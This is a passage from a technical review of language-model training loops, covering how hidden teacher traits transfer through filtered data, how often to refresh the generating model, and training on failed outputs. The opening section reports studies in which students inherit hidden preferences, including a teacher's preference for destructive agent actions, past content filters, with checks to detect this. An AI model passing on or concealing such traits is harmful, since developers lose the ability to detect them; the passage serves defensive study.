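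Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks (the rank sets the size of these matrices) and none with full fine-tuning. The effect also mostly vanished when the system prompt at testing differed from the one in training. Feng and colleagues dispute the finding about rank. After tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, they found the strongest transfer at the lowest rank. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Adding more distinct examples strengthened transfer, and with far more data it appeared under full fine-tuning too, so a large filtered dataset from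 one teacher does not protect against it.

Developers rarely train on random numbers, but a related effect called phantom transfer occurs with answers to everyday instructions. The teacher has a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, and a language model given a description of that preference filters out answers that hint at it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues report that in this case people and language models can often find subtle traces of it in the remaining text, which may explain why the preference also passes between unrelated models.

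Stricter content filters have not reliably helped. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained agents on the records of a teacher that preferred destructive actions, after a keyword filter had removed the destructive ones. Adding a language-model filter removed only 1 of 1,200 records. The rate of transfer averaged 41.8% over three runs, compared with 35.5% with the keyword filter alone, but the runs varied so much that the increase means little.

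These experiments filtered for format or for signs of the trait, and none used a reward model that scores quality. There is no particular reason to expect a quality filter to remove a hidden preference, and the selection itself can introduce one. From an existing preference dataset, Feng and colleagues kept the pairs for which a biasing system prompt most increased a teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. Students trained on these pairs with DPO acquired the bias, although the teacher had written none of the answers. Selection by a reward model with a systematic preference could in principle pass on that preference in the same way, but this has not been tested. It is also unknown whether online RL passes on such traits. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generating model and its prompts affect what a student inherits, but it used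 only SFT and makes no claim about RL.

### Checks for a mixed pool

The developer compares each source's share of the candidates with its share of the selected outputs. If a model supplies a quarter of the candidates but 60% of the selected outputs, either its outputs are better or the reward model is biased towards them. People can test this by comparing selected outputs from that source with rejected ones from the others, without knowing which is which. If they have no clear preference, the developer can cap the source's share or select the best output from each source separately.

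**Score distribution by source.** Before comparing sources, the developer should subtract each prompt's average score, because scores from different prompts may have different offsets. The comparison is fair only if every source answered the same prompts. Plotting the remaining differences against length and formatting shows whether these features explain why a source scores higher. For DPO pairs, training a simple classifier to tell preferred from rejected outputs is also useful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on data that such a classifier separated easily tended to be less safe.

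**Likelihood under the student.** RRHF's $p_i$, the average log-probability per token, shows how far an output is from what the student would write. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) cautions that length often distorts selection by log-probability, so the developer should compare outputs of similar length for the same prompt. The developer should also inspect very improbable outputs, because they may contain a method the student lacks or an odd format not worth copying. Keeping only the most probable outputs would remove both. When all the candidates come from one teacher, using its stored likelihoods in place of the student's can save compute. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* found that the outputs most likely under a teacher were also highly likely under the students it tested.

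**Unrelated behaviour after training.** None of these measurements reveal hidden traits, so the developer has to test the student for them. A useful control is a second student trained on the same prompts with outputs from its own unprompted base model. Feng and colleagues recommend testing with both direct questions about preferences and everyday requests, such as telling a short story. This is because some of their students gave a neutral answer when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in their stories.

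## How often to refresh the model that generates the data

A loop that makes more than one update per batch trains partly on outputs from an earlier version of the policy. The refresh interval determines how far the policy can move from that version before new outputs replace the old ones.

| The generating model changes | Updates between changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never | the whole run | a single round of RFT, DPO on outputs sampled in advance |
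| Once per round | tens to thousands | ReST, ReST-EM, Llama 2-Chat's filtered rounds |
| Periodically during training | about 5 to 100 | semi-online DPO, RRHF's online runs |
| After a few updates | 2 or more | PPO |
| At every update | 1 | most open-source versions of GRPO |

Refreshing the model more often doesn't by itself require more generated text. A run that uses 64,000 prompts once each, 64 per update, needs the same number of outputs whether it generates them all at the start or in 1,000 separate batches. A long interval between refreshes saves generation only if the loop reuses its outputs. A long interval also lets the operator generate all its outputs in parallel, without waiting for training.

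### What goes stale

As the policy improves, its new outputs become as good as the stored ones. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the policy learns best-of-8 selection perfectly. Its outputs then average 1.42 standard deviations above the old mean, the same as the selected outputs it trained on. More passes over those outputs cannot raise this average. Best-of-8 selection on new samples from the improved policy would give training outputs that average 2.34 standard deviations above the old mean.

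When a verifier selects the outputs, a stale dataset also leaves out problems the policy has since learned to solve. If the success rate on a prompt was 5% when the data were generated, eight samples had a 34% chance of containing a correct solution. If the rate has since risen to 30%, eight new samples would have a 94% chance.

The policy's mistakes also change during training. If it picks up a new habit, such as breaking off replies early, the stored outputs don't contain that habit, so no stored pair penalises it. Best-of-K selection on new samples from the current policy could still discourage the habit, because replies that break off would tend to score lower. With a contrastive loss, the policy also learns little more from old mistakes. DPO's gradient for a pair contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the gap $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$. The factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when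 the gap is zero, and 0.05 once the gap reaches 3.

Repeated passes over the same outputs can also make the model memorise their wording, so the SFT loss can keep falling even when the model's answers to new prompts have stopped improving. Long intervals often involve more repeated passes, so an experiment that changes the interval may also change the number of passes.

### Early evidence from a few rounds

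Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, designed their loop to get as much as possible from each set of samples. They trained translation models with a learned reward model and, in their main experiments, the SFT loss:

1. In the Grow step, sample many translations of each sentence from the current policy, add them to the original human translations and score everything.
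2. In the Improve step, keep the translations that score above a threshold and fine-tune the policy on them until the reward on held-out sentences stops rising.
3. Repeat the Improve step on the same data with a higher threshold and a lower learning rate, starting from the policy that the previous step produced.
4. Return to the Grow step with the final policy.

The thresholds came from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold selects a better but smaller training set from old samples. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 1% average 2.67 but contain only a tenth as many samples. Gulcehre and colleagues lower the learning rate because language models quickly overfit small datasets.

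On a German-to-English dataset, the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, was:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT on the original data | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online RL (PPO) | 71.6 |

Filtering one set of samples ever more strictly added 5.9 points. Drawing a new set, in a second Grow step, added another 5.3 but doubled the number of samples from 16 to 32 million. On an internal English-to-Chinese dataset, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

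The PPO run used 24 million samples. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that PPO was exploiting the reward model. But PPO gained less than one point on the reward it was maximising, so the run may instead have been poorly tuned.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to plain SFT, but they rated the version with a single Grow step highest, even though further Grow steps kept raising the reward. The reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the data it started with, so Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on newly labelled outputs between Grow steps.

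The supply of problems seems to have been the limit in ReST-EM, which used verifiers and the SFT loss. In each round, Singh and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models on them.

On MATH, test accuracy rose over several rounds, though the gains after the first were small. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered accuracy on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising roughly linearly. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which new solutions to the same problems evidently did not prevent. Overfitting would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems as MATH.

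Singh and colleagues also tested whether several rounds are better than one large one. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem brought the largest PaLM 2 model to 40.3% on MATH. Two ordinary rounds reached 41% with two-thirds as many samples, and three reached 41.9%. These differences favour refreshing, but they are small. In another experiment, accuracy dropped slightly when the number of training questions doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, which they said might be due to variance between runs.

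After refreshing the generating model, a developer can continue training from its weights, as ReST does, or restart from the base model in each round, as ReST-EM does. In a comparison on code, the two approaches scored about the same on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval. Restarting prevents small changes unrelated to the task from accumulating over the rounds.

Whether the data comes from the current model can also matter less than how many training problems it covers. The small PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions, with several per problem, than from the solutions it generated itself in ReST-EM. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the large model having solved more of the training problems.

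### Refresh intervals from one update to never

ReST and ReST-EM both use long rounds, so they cannot show what refreshing much more often would add. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the refresh interval. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss and copied the trained weights to the generating model every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates, or never. They call the intermediate settings semi-online. They also ran GRPO, but only with a refresh at every update, because they considered its theory unclear for older data.

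**Mathematics with a verifier.** The training set had about 257,000 problems, with 64 per update. For each problem, the method paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one, and skipped the problem if all solutions were correct or all were wrong. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
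| DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the model every 100 updates did about as well as refreshing it at every update, given standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500 and around 5 points on AMC23. Both did better than never refreshing it.

The gap between refreshing and never refreshing has a second possible cause. The refreshed DPO runs also updated the reference model in the DPO loss, while the offline run kept it fixed. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in online training on mathematics, training became unstable, with extremely short responses and a falling validation reward. A cleaner comparison would have updated the reference model in the offline run too.

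**Chat prompts with a reward model.** The reference model stayed fixed throughout the instruction-following runs, so they isolate the effect of the refresh interval better. The runs used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and made 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, chose the best and worst response to each prompt. The table gives scores on two benchmarks in which a language model compares answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

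| Training | Refresh interval | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | never | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, a refresh interval of 10 achieved 95% of the improvement from offline to fully online DPO (an interval of 1). On Arena-Hard, an interval of 5 achieved 95% of the improvement, but an interval of 10 achieved only 39%, and its confidence interval does not overlap with that of fully online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly, which holds for an interval of 5 but is less certain for 10.

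Refreshing the model every 100 updates worked well in the mathematics runs, which used a verifier, but was too unstable in the chat runs, which used a reward model. In the mathematics runs, 100 updates cover 6,400 problems, about 2.5% of the training set. In the chat runs, 32 updates cover all 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates go through them three times with the same old model generating the responses. The chat runs also used a DPO coefficient $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which holds the policy less tightly to the reference model. The experiment does not show whether the repetition, the weaker constraint or the reward model itself caused the instability.

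These interval comparisons used the DPO loss. They are direct evidence about refreshing, but they apply to filtered fine-tuning only by analogy, because SFT has no rejected output to learn from. Lanchantin and colleagues added an SFT term for the preferred response to their online and semi-online mathematics runs and found no benefit, but they did not run SFT on its own.

### The same question with the SFT loss

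In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the SFT loss directly. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. At each refresh, the policy generated enough data for N updates, with N between 1 and 64. With N = 16, the last update before a refresh used outputs from a policy 15 updates old. Each run made 256 updates of 512 samples, so changing N did not change the total amount of data. To measure true quality, they used a larger reward model, which had labelled the training data for the smaller one.

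PPO was the best method at N = 1 and did almost as well at N = 2, but its win rate against human-written summaries fell steadily as N grew further. Staler data slowed PPO's progress without changing the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Online DPO, which samples two outputs from the policy and ranks them with the reward model, was the most robust to increases in N and the only method that learned a reasonable amount at N = 64.

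Filtered fine-tuning, here SFT on the better of two outputs, also performed worse as the data became staler. It used the same two samples per prompt as online DPO, so Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that DPO's tolerance of stale data may come from its contrastive loss. This may be because DPO's gradient shrinks for pairs the policy has already learned, whereas SFT keeps training the policy to imitate old outputs even after it can produce better ones.

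Developers often run filtered fine-tuning with long intervals between refreshes, but this result suggests that they do so for convenience, not because the SFT loss tolerates stale data especially well. An interval that works for DPO may be too long for SFT. The evidence is limited because best-of-2 is weak selection and the model was small. With online DPO, policies of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters tolerated stale data better than the 410-million-parameter one, and the same may be true of SFT. Using a larger reward model did not improve tolerance.

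### Why online RL systems accept stale data

A strictly on-policy loop alternates between generating and training, so part of the hardware is often idle. If each stage takes a minute on its own set of processors, one update takes two minutes. An asynchronous system runs both stages at once, training on the previous batch while it generates the next. Each update then takes one minute, but its data come from the model as it was one update earlier.

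Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this tradeoff by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as a general chatbot, using online DPO and a reward model. The synchronous and asynchronous versions both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, up from 31.8% before this training, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On grade-school mathematics with a verifier, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training and 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training. The one-update delay in the asynchronous runs caused no measurable loss in performance.

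There were two other ways to use idle processors, but both moved the policy further from its starting point for the same win rate. When generation was the slower stage, making two or three updates on each batch raised the win rate per generated sample for the two smaller summarisation models. When training was the slower stage, generating four outputs instead of two and training on the best and worst halved the number of updates needed.

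A synchronous system wastes more time waiting when outputs vary in length. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, one prompt in a batch can take far longer to answer than the rest, and the system has to wait for it. Asynchronous training could also make it easier to spread a run over several data centres, because the model's weights need to move between them less often.

GRPO still requires some waiting in an asynchronous system, because it can't compute advantages until every output in a group is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that quick outputs become stale while the slowest one finishes.

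*COPC* (2026), a paper on correcting for old data in asynchronous RL, cites AReaL and LlamaRL as examples of large systems built on this principle. Other designs try to gain speed without using stale data. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that generates and trains at the same time while staying strictly on-policy, and reports substantially higher throughput with comparable training results.

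### How stale the data can be

The number of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness, because a high learning rate moves the policy further in each update. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u_j$ the optimiser's step at update $j$, then after $k$ updates since the last refresh the parameters have moved by

$$\theta_t - \theta_{\text{gen}} = \eta \sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1} u_j,$$

where $\theta_{\text{gen}}$ are the parameters of the model that generated the data. With a refresh every $S$ updates, $k$ runs from 0 to $S-1$ and averages $(S-1)/2$. The distance between the two models therefore grows roughly with the product $S\eta$.

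Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that this product approximately determines whether training is stable. They ran GRPO with a verifier on Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, without any special correction for stale data, and varied $S$ and $\eta$. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$. If the limit is $2 \times 10^{-6}$ when the model is refreshed every 16 updates, it would be about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ when the model is refreshed every 64 updates.

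They suggest the following mechanism. Stale data slightly bias each update. Each refresh removes the bias, but if the bias tends to push the policy in the direction it is already moving, the drift can persist across refreshes. Eventually the policy leaves the region where GRPO's objective is reliable, and the reward drops abruptly.

Above the stability limit, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. A run that collapses after 400 updates would last about 800 at half the learning rate, unless the lower rate is below the limit. A 500-update trial at the lower rate would therefore show no collapse, whether or not that rate is below the limit.

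These laws describe GRPO, and Song and colleagues did not test SFT or DPO. But the point about distance applies to any loss. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same learning rate at every interval, so the policy could move further between refreshes when the interval was longer. A lower rate might have stabilised the run with an interval of 100.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure staleness by how unequal the importance weights of the stored outputs are. The effective sample size expresses this as an equivalent number of equally weighted outputs, usually computed as

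$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of 64 outputs with equal weights is 64. If one output has a weight of 50 and the other 63 each have a weight of 1, it is about 5. Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisier gradients. Their method reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adjusts the baseline for old data. They report stable training on outputs up to 128 updates old.

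*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method designed for old data equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code with significantly fewer samples. How long online RL can go between refreshes therefore depends on the method. Plain GRPO needs a short interval or a low learning rate, while methods built for stale data can reuse it for much longer.

### Choosing an interval

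The best interval between refreshes depends on the loss, the learning rate, the number of prompts and the quality of the reward, so the developer has to find it by experiment. For filtered fine-tuning, a reasonable starting point is two passes over each round's selected outputs, as in RAFT.

The first step is to set aside test prompts, some similar to the training prompts and some covering other abilities. The second group matters because training can damage skills that its reward does not measure. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. If a reward model selects the data, people or a different reward model should judge quality on the test prompts.

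**2. The developer records a baseline at each refresh.** They also generate K outputs for each test prompt, without training on them, and record the average score of all outputs and the average score of the best output per prompt. The first average is the policy's starting point, and the second is a rough estimate of how far one round of selection could take it. The developer also records the share of outputs that pass the filter and the training prompts that have no passing outputs.

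**3. Sample from the current policy several times per round.** A few hundred prompts are enough for a rough check of these signs:

| Measurement | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on test prompts | It approaches the recorded best-of-K average, or levels off | Refresh |
| Acceptance rate at the old threshold | It has risen several-fold, for example from 10% to 40% | Refresh and raise the threshold |
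| New samples for prompts that had no passing output | Many now have one | Refresh |
| Training score and test score | Training score rises while test score stalls or falls | Return to the best checkpoint, then refresh |
| KL divergence from the generating model | It is far above what the selection rule implies | Make fewer passes or lower the learning rate |
| Reward and independent quality score | Reward rises while quality does not | Stop and repair the reward model |

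The average score will often level off well below the best-of-K score, as it did in RAFT. If refreshing the model does not restart progress on the test prompts, as in the second round on APPS, the loop probably needs new prompts.

**4. The developer can compare the KL divergence with its expected size.** This is the policy's divergence from the model that generated the data, measured in the same way as for the KL penalty. A policy that has learned best-of-8 selection perfectly is at most 1.20 nats from that model. With a verifier that passes a share $p$ of outputs, the corresponding figure is $-\log p$, or 1.39 nats when a quarter pass. Memorisation produces much larger values on the training prompts. If the policy always repeats one stored output of 200 tokens, to which the generating model gave an average log-probability of −0.36 per token, the divergence on that prompt is 72 nats. The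 developer needs to check the total divergence from the original model separately.

To test whether the refresh interval is too long, the developer can copy the policy halfway through a round. One copy continues on the stored data, and the other trains for the same number of updates on newly generated data. If the second copy scores clearly higher on the test prompts, the interval is too long. If the two score about the same, the developer can lengthen it. Repeating the test with another random seed guards against mistaking ordinary variation for an effect.

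**6. The right learning rate depends on the interval.** For GRPO, Song and colleagues recommend a coarse sweep over both settings to find where training becomes unstable, and several failed runs to estimate how long training lasts at an unstable setting before it collapses. Doubling the interval then requires roughly halving the learning rate. The chosen pair still needs a trial as long as the intended run, because a shorter trial may end before training collapses.

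## What is lost by discarding low-scoring outputs

Best-of-32 selection trains on one output in 32 and discards the rest, which took just as much compute to generate. Online RL and contrastive losses use those outputs too. In experiments with verifiers, ignoring them lowered accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than ten points. The size of the drop depends on the task, the details of the filtered loop and whether the developer measures success over one attempt or many.

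### Where the probability goes

Suppose a policy has four possible outputs for a prompt. A and B are correct, and C and D are wrong. Each output's probability is proportional to $e^{z}$, where $z$ is its logit, the raw number the network computes for it. One update on a sampled output $y$ with weight $w$ and step size 1 changes the logit of each output $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v = w\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = y] - \pi_v\big),$$

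where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the sampled output and 0 for the others. The batch happens to contain A and C. Filtered fine-tuning trains on A with weight +1, and a pure penalty trains on C with weight −1.

| | A (correct, sampled) | B (correct, not sampled) | C (wrong, sampled) | D (wrong, not sampled) | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.28 |
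| Raise A | 0.536 | 0.080 | 0.238 | 0.145 | 0.617 | 1.16 |
| Lower C | 0.414 | 0.113 | 0.224 | 0.249 | 0.526 | 1.29 |
| Both, at half weight | 0.477 | 0.096 | 0.234 | 0.193 | 0.573 | 1.24 |

Raising the probability of A gives the largest immediate gain in the success rate, but B, which is also correct, loses a fifth of its probability. Lowering the probability of C raises that of both correct outputs, but also that of D, which is incorrect, because a penalty on C doesn't indicate which of the alternatives is right.

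The table shows a single draw. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, the two updates are the same, as the gradient equivalence implies. Both change the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.18, +0.06, −0.16 and −0.08. The methods differ in the noise around that average. Suppose training has eliminated C and D, leaving A at 0.75 and B at 0.25. Filtered fine-tuning still makes an update on every sample, raising A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. These updates cancel on average, but they add up to a random drift, and once B has become rare, the policy seldom samples it again. Penalizing failed outputs produces no update here, since neither A nor B fails. Making several updates on one batch increases the drift because each update repeats that batch's sampling noise.

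Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, apply the same analysis to single tokens. Their loss uses the token's probability instead of its logarithm, so the change in the sampled token's logit is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. A token with probability 0.5 in a wrong solution gets a penalty of 0.25, and one with probability 0.99 gets about 0.01. The penalty therefore leaves ordinary grammar largely intact, even though it appears in every wrong solution, because the model produces it with near certainty. The probability taken from a token goes to alternatives that the model already assigns high probability.

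Zhu and colleagues show that an entropy bonus, a term that directly rewards varied outputs, lowers the probability of the most likely tokens the most, including correct ones. It also raises the probability of implausible tokens because they are improbable.

### RAFT++ and GRPO on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues tested how much these effects matter in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. A verifier gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tuned each algorithm separately and measured average accuracy over 16 answers per problem on three benchmarks: Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench. The averages, in per cent, were:

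| Training | Wrong outputs used in training | Qwen, 7B | LLaMA, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | none | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | none | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | as the rejected half of each pair | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | all | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | all | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | only where some outputs pass | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | only where some outputs pass | 56.4 | 28.5 |

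Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on LLaMA. RAFT++ closed most of that gap without using wrong outputs, by adding PPO's importance ratio and clip. It ended 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 behind on LLaMA, and it beat PPO and plain REINFORCE on both models. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread across training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

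For each token of a kept output, RAFT++ maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big) = \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\epsilon).$$

The clip's lower limit has no effect because every kept output has a positive weight. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, since 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. The clip restrains increases in the probability of rare tokens more than common ones, which can also reduce variety.

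RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO early in training, but its progress slowed around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it. The policy's entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and the slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues infer that the policy no longer produced enough different solutions to learn from.

They tested this explanation by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 in a LLaMA run ("clip higher"), which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. Entropy became more stable, and the run did better than ordinary RAFT++ in the later stages. This supports the explanation, although a looser clip also permits larger updates. Developers can therefore recover some of the variety that training on wrong outputs would have preserved, without using those outputs.

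### Prompts with no correct output

REINFORCE used every wrong output and scored below RAFT++ on both models, so more negative examples are not always better. To find out which ones cause harm, Xiong and colleagues trained the LLaMA model with six versions of REINFORCE. Removing prompts on which every output was wrong improved training reward the most. Removing prompts on which every output was correct helped little. Reinforce-Rej, the version that removes both kinds, gave slightly more reward and steadier entropy.

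When all four outputs fail, plain REINFORCE gives each a weight of −1 and has no correct output to make more likely. The probability moves to other outputs that were already likely under the policy, and on a hard problem most of those are also wrong. GRPO gives every output to such a prompt an advantage of zero, so it skips the prompt automatically. Xiong and colleagues conclude that skipping these prompts accounts for most of GRPO's improvement over REINFORCE. The final scores support this, since Reinforce-Rej closes the whole gap with GRPO on both models.

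In the same experiment, one version only subtracted the prompt's average reward. This also gives every output a weight of zero when all of them fail, but that version moved further from the starting model and gained no reward. So although the ablation is good evidence that dropping prompts whose outputs all fail helps REINFORCE, it is weaker evidence that this explains GRPO's success.

Negative examples can still be useful despite this finding. Reinforce-Rej and GRPO both penalise wrong outputs on prompts that produce some correct and some wrong ones, and in these experiments a wrong output helps when the same batch contains a correct one for comparison.

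Skipping prompts whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect wastes generation on easy prompts as well as hard ones. At a 95% success rate, all 16 outputs for a prompt are correct 44% of the time. In a GRPO run with 16 outputs per prompt, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found no correct output on nearly 45% of prompts early in training and about 35% at the end. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and discards those with unanimous results.

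Several later methods penalise these failures selectively. *Know What You Know* (2026) gives each output in an all-wrong group an advantage of −1, scaled by the policy's entropy. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) penalises failures more when the policy is still uncertain and has plausible alternatives, on the grounds that small changes to the policy can make it succeed on such prompts. Both methods rely on a verifier.

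### Success in one attempt and in many

Average accuracy can rise even as a model's outputs become less varied. Suppose a model solves each problem in 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. If training makes the model always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the others, pass@1 triples, but pass@16 falls to 60%.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect by training on correct outputs only, on wrong outputs only, and on both. They used a verifier, the 7,500 training problems of MATH and eight outputs per problem. Their positive-only version samples from the current policy and uses the ratio and the clip, so it is close to RAFT++. Weighted-REINFORCE, a method they propose, gives correct outputs a weight of 0.1 and wrong ones a weight of −1. Pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, was:

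| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 46.7 |
| Correct outputs only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong outputs only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 24.1 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 |

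Training on correct outputs alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 11 points, but the share of problems that the model failed to solve in 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. Training on wrong outputs alone raised pass@1 slightly more and left that share unchanged. Entropy fell quickly when the model trained only on correct outputs, stayed near its original level when it trained only on wrong ones, and ended in between under PPO and GRPO.

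These results are compatible with the small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO, because Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy (pass@1), and positive-only training loses most at larger k. The loss matters to developers who plan to select among several answers at inference or run another round of filtering, since both depend on varied candidates.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on prompts where every output fails. Zhu and colleagues penalised those prompts in full and still got good results, possibly because their model already solved 63% of MATH problems on the first attempt, so such prompts were probably much rarer than in Numina-Math.

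In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning, in its non-reasoning mode. Pass@1 on MATH rose to 94.0% with negative-only training and to 93.9% with GRPO, close to the 94.5% that the untrained model reaches in its reasoning mode. Positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on two of the three benchmarks. It reinforced the model's most common way of answering in that mode, which made the better way harder to reach.

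Negative-only training depends on the model having good alternatives to the outputs being penalised. The experiments used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. Performance did not decline with Weighted-REINFORCE, so even a small weight on correct outputs seems to stabilise training.

*EAPO* (2026) repeated the comparison of positive-only and negative-only training on open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B. Positive-only training again reduced entropy quickly and also shortened the answers, while negative-only training kept entropy higher and made the answers longer.

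### Supervised losses that include failures

A developer can keep a supervised loss and still learn from failures, but reversing the sign of the SFT loss for those failures can make training unstable. The SFT loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and its negative can fall without limit as the output's probability approaches zero. On a stored dataset, training keeps lowering the probability of the same failure long after the policy has stopped producing it. *RIFT* (2026) starts from this signed loss and develops a reward-weighted form of SFT intended to use negative samples without the instability.

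Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, introduced, obtains a bounded penalty from a simple identity. If the old policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, its outputs are a mixture of correct and wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi^{+} + (1-p)\,\pi^{-}.$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the old policy restricted to correct outputs, which filtered fine-tuning tries to learn, and $\pi^{-}$ is the old policy restricted to wrong ones. In the example with four outputs, $p = 0.4$, $\pi^{+}$ gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, and $\pi^{-}$ gives C 0.67 and D 0.33. Knowing the old policy and $p$, one can calculate either part from the other. NFT therefore defines a negative policy in terms of the policy in training,

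$$\pi_\theta^{-} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - p\,\pi_\theta}{1-p},$$

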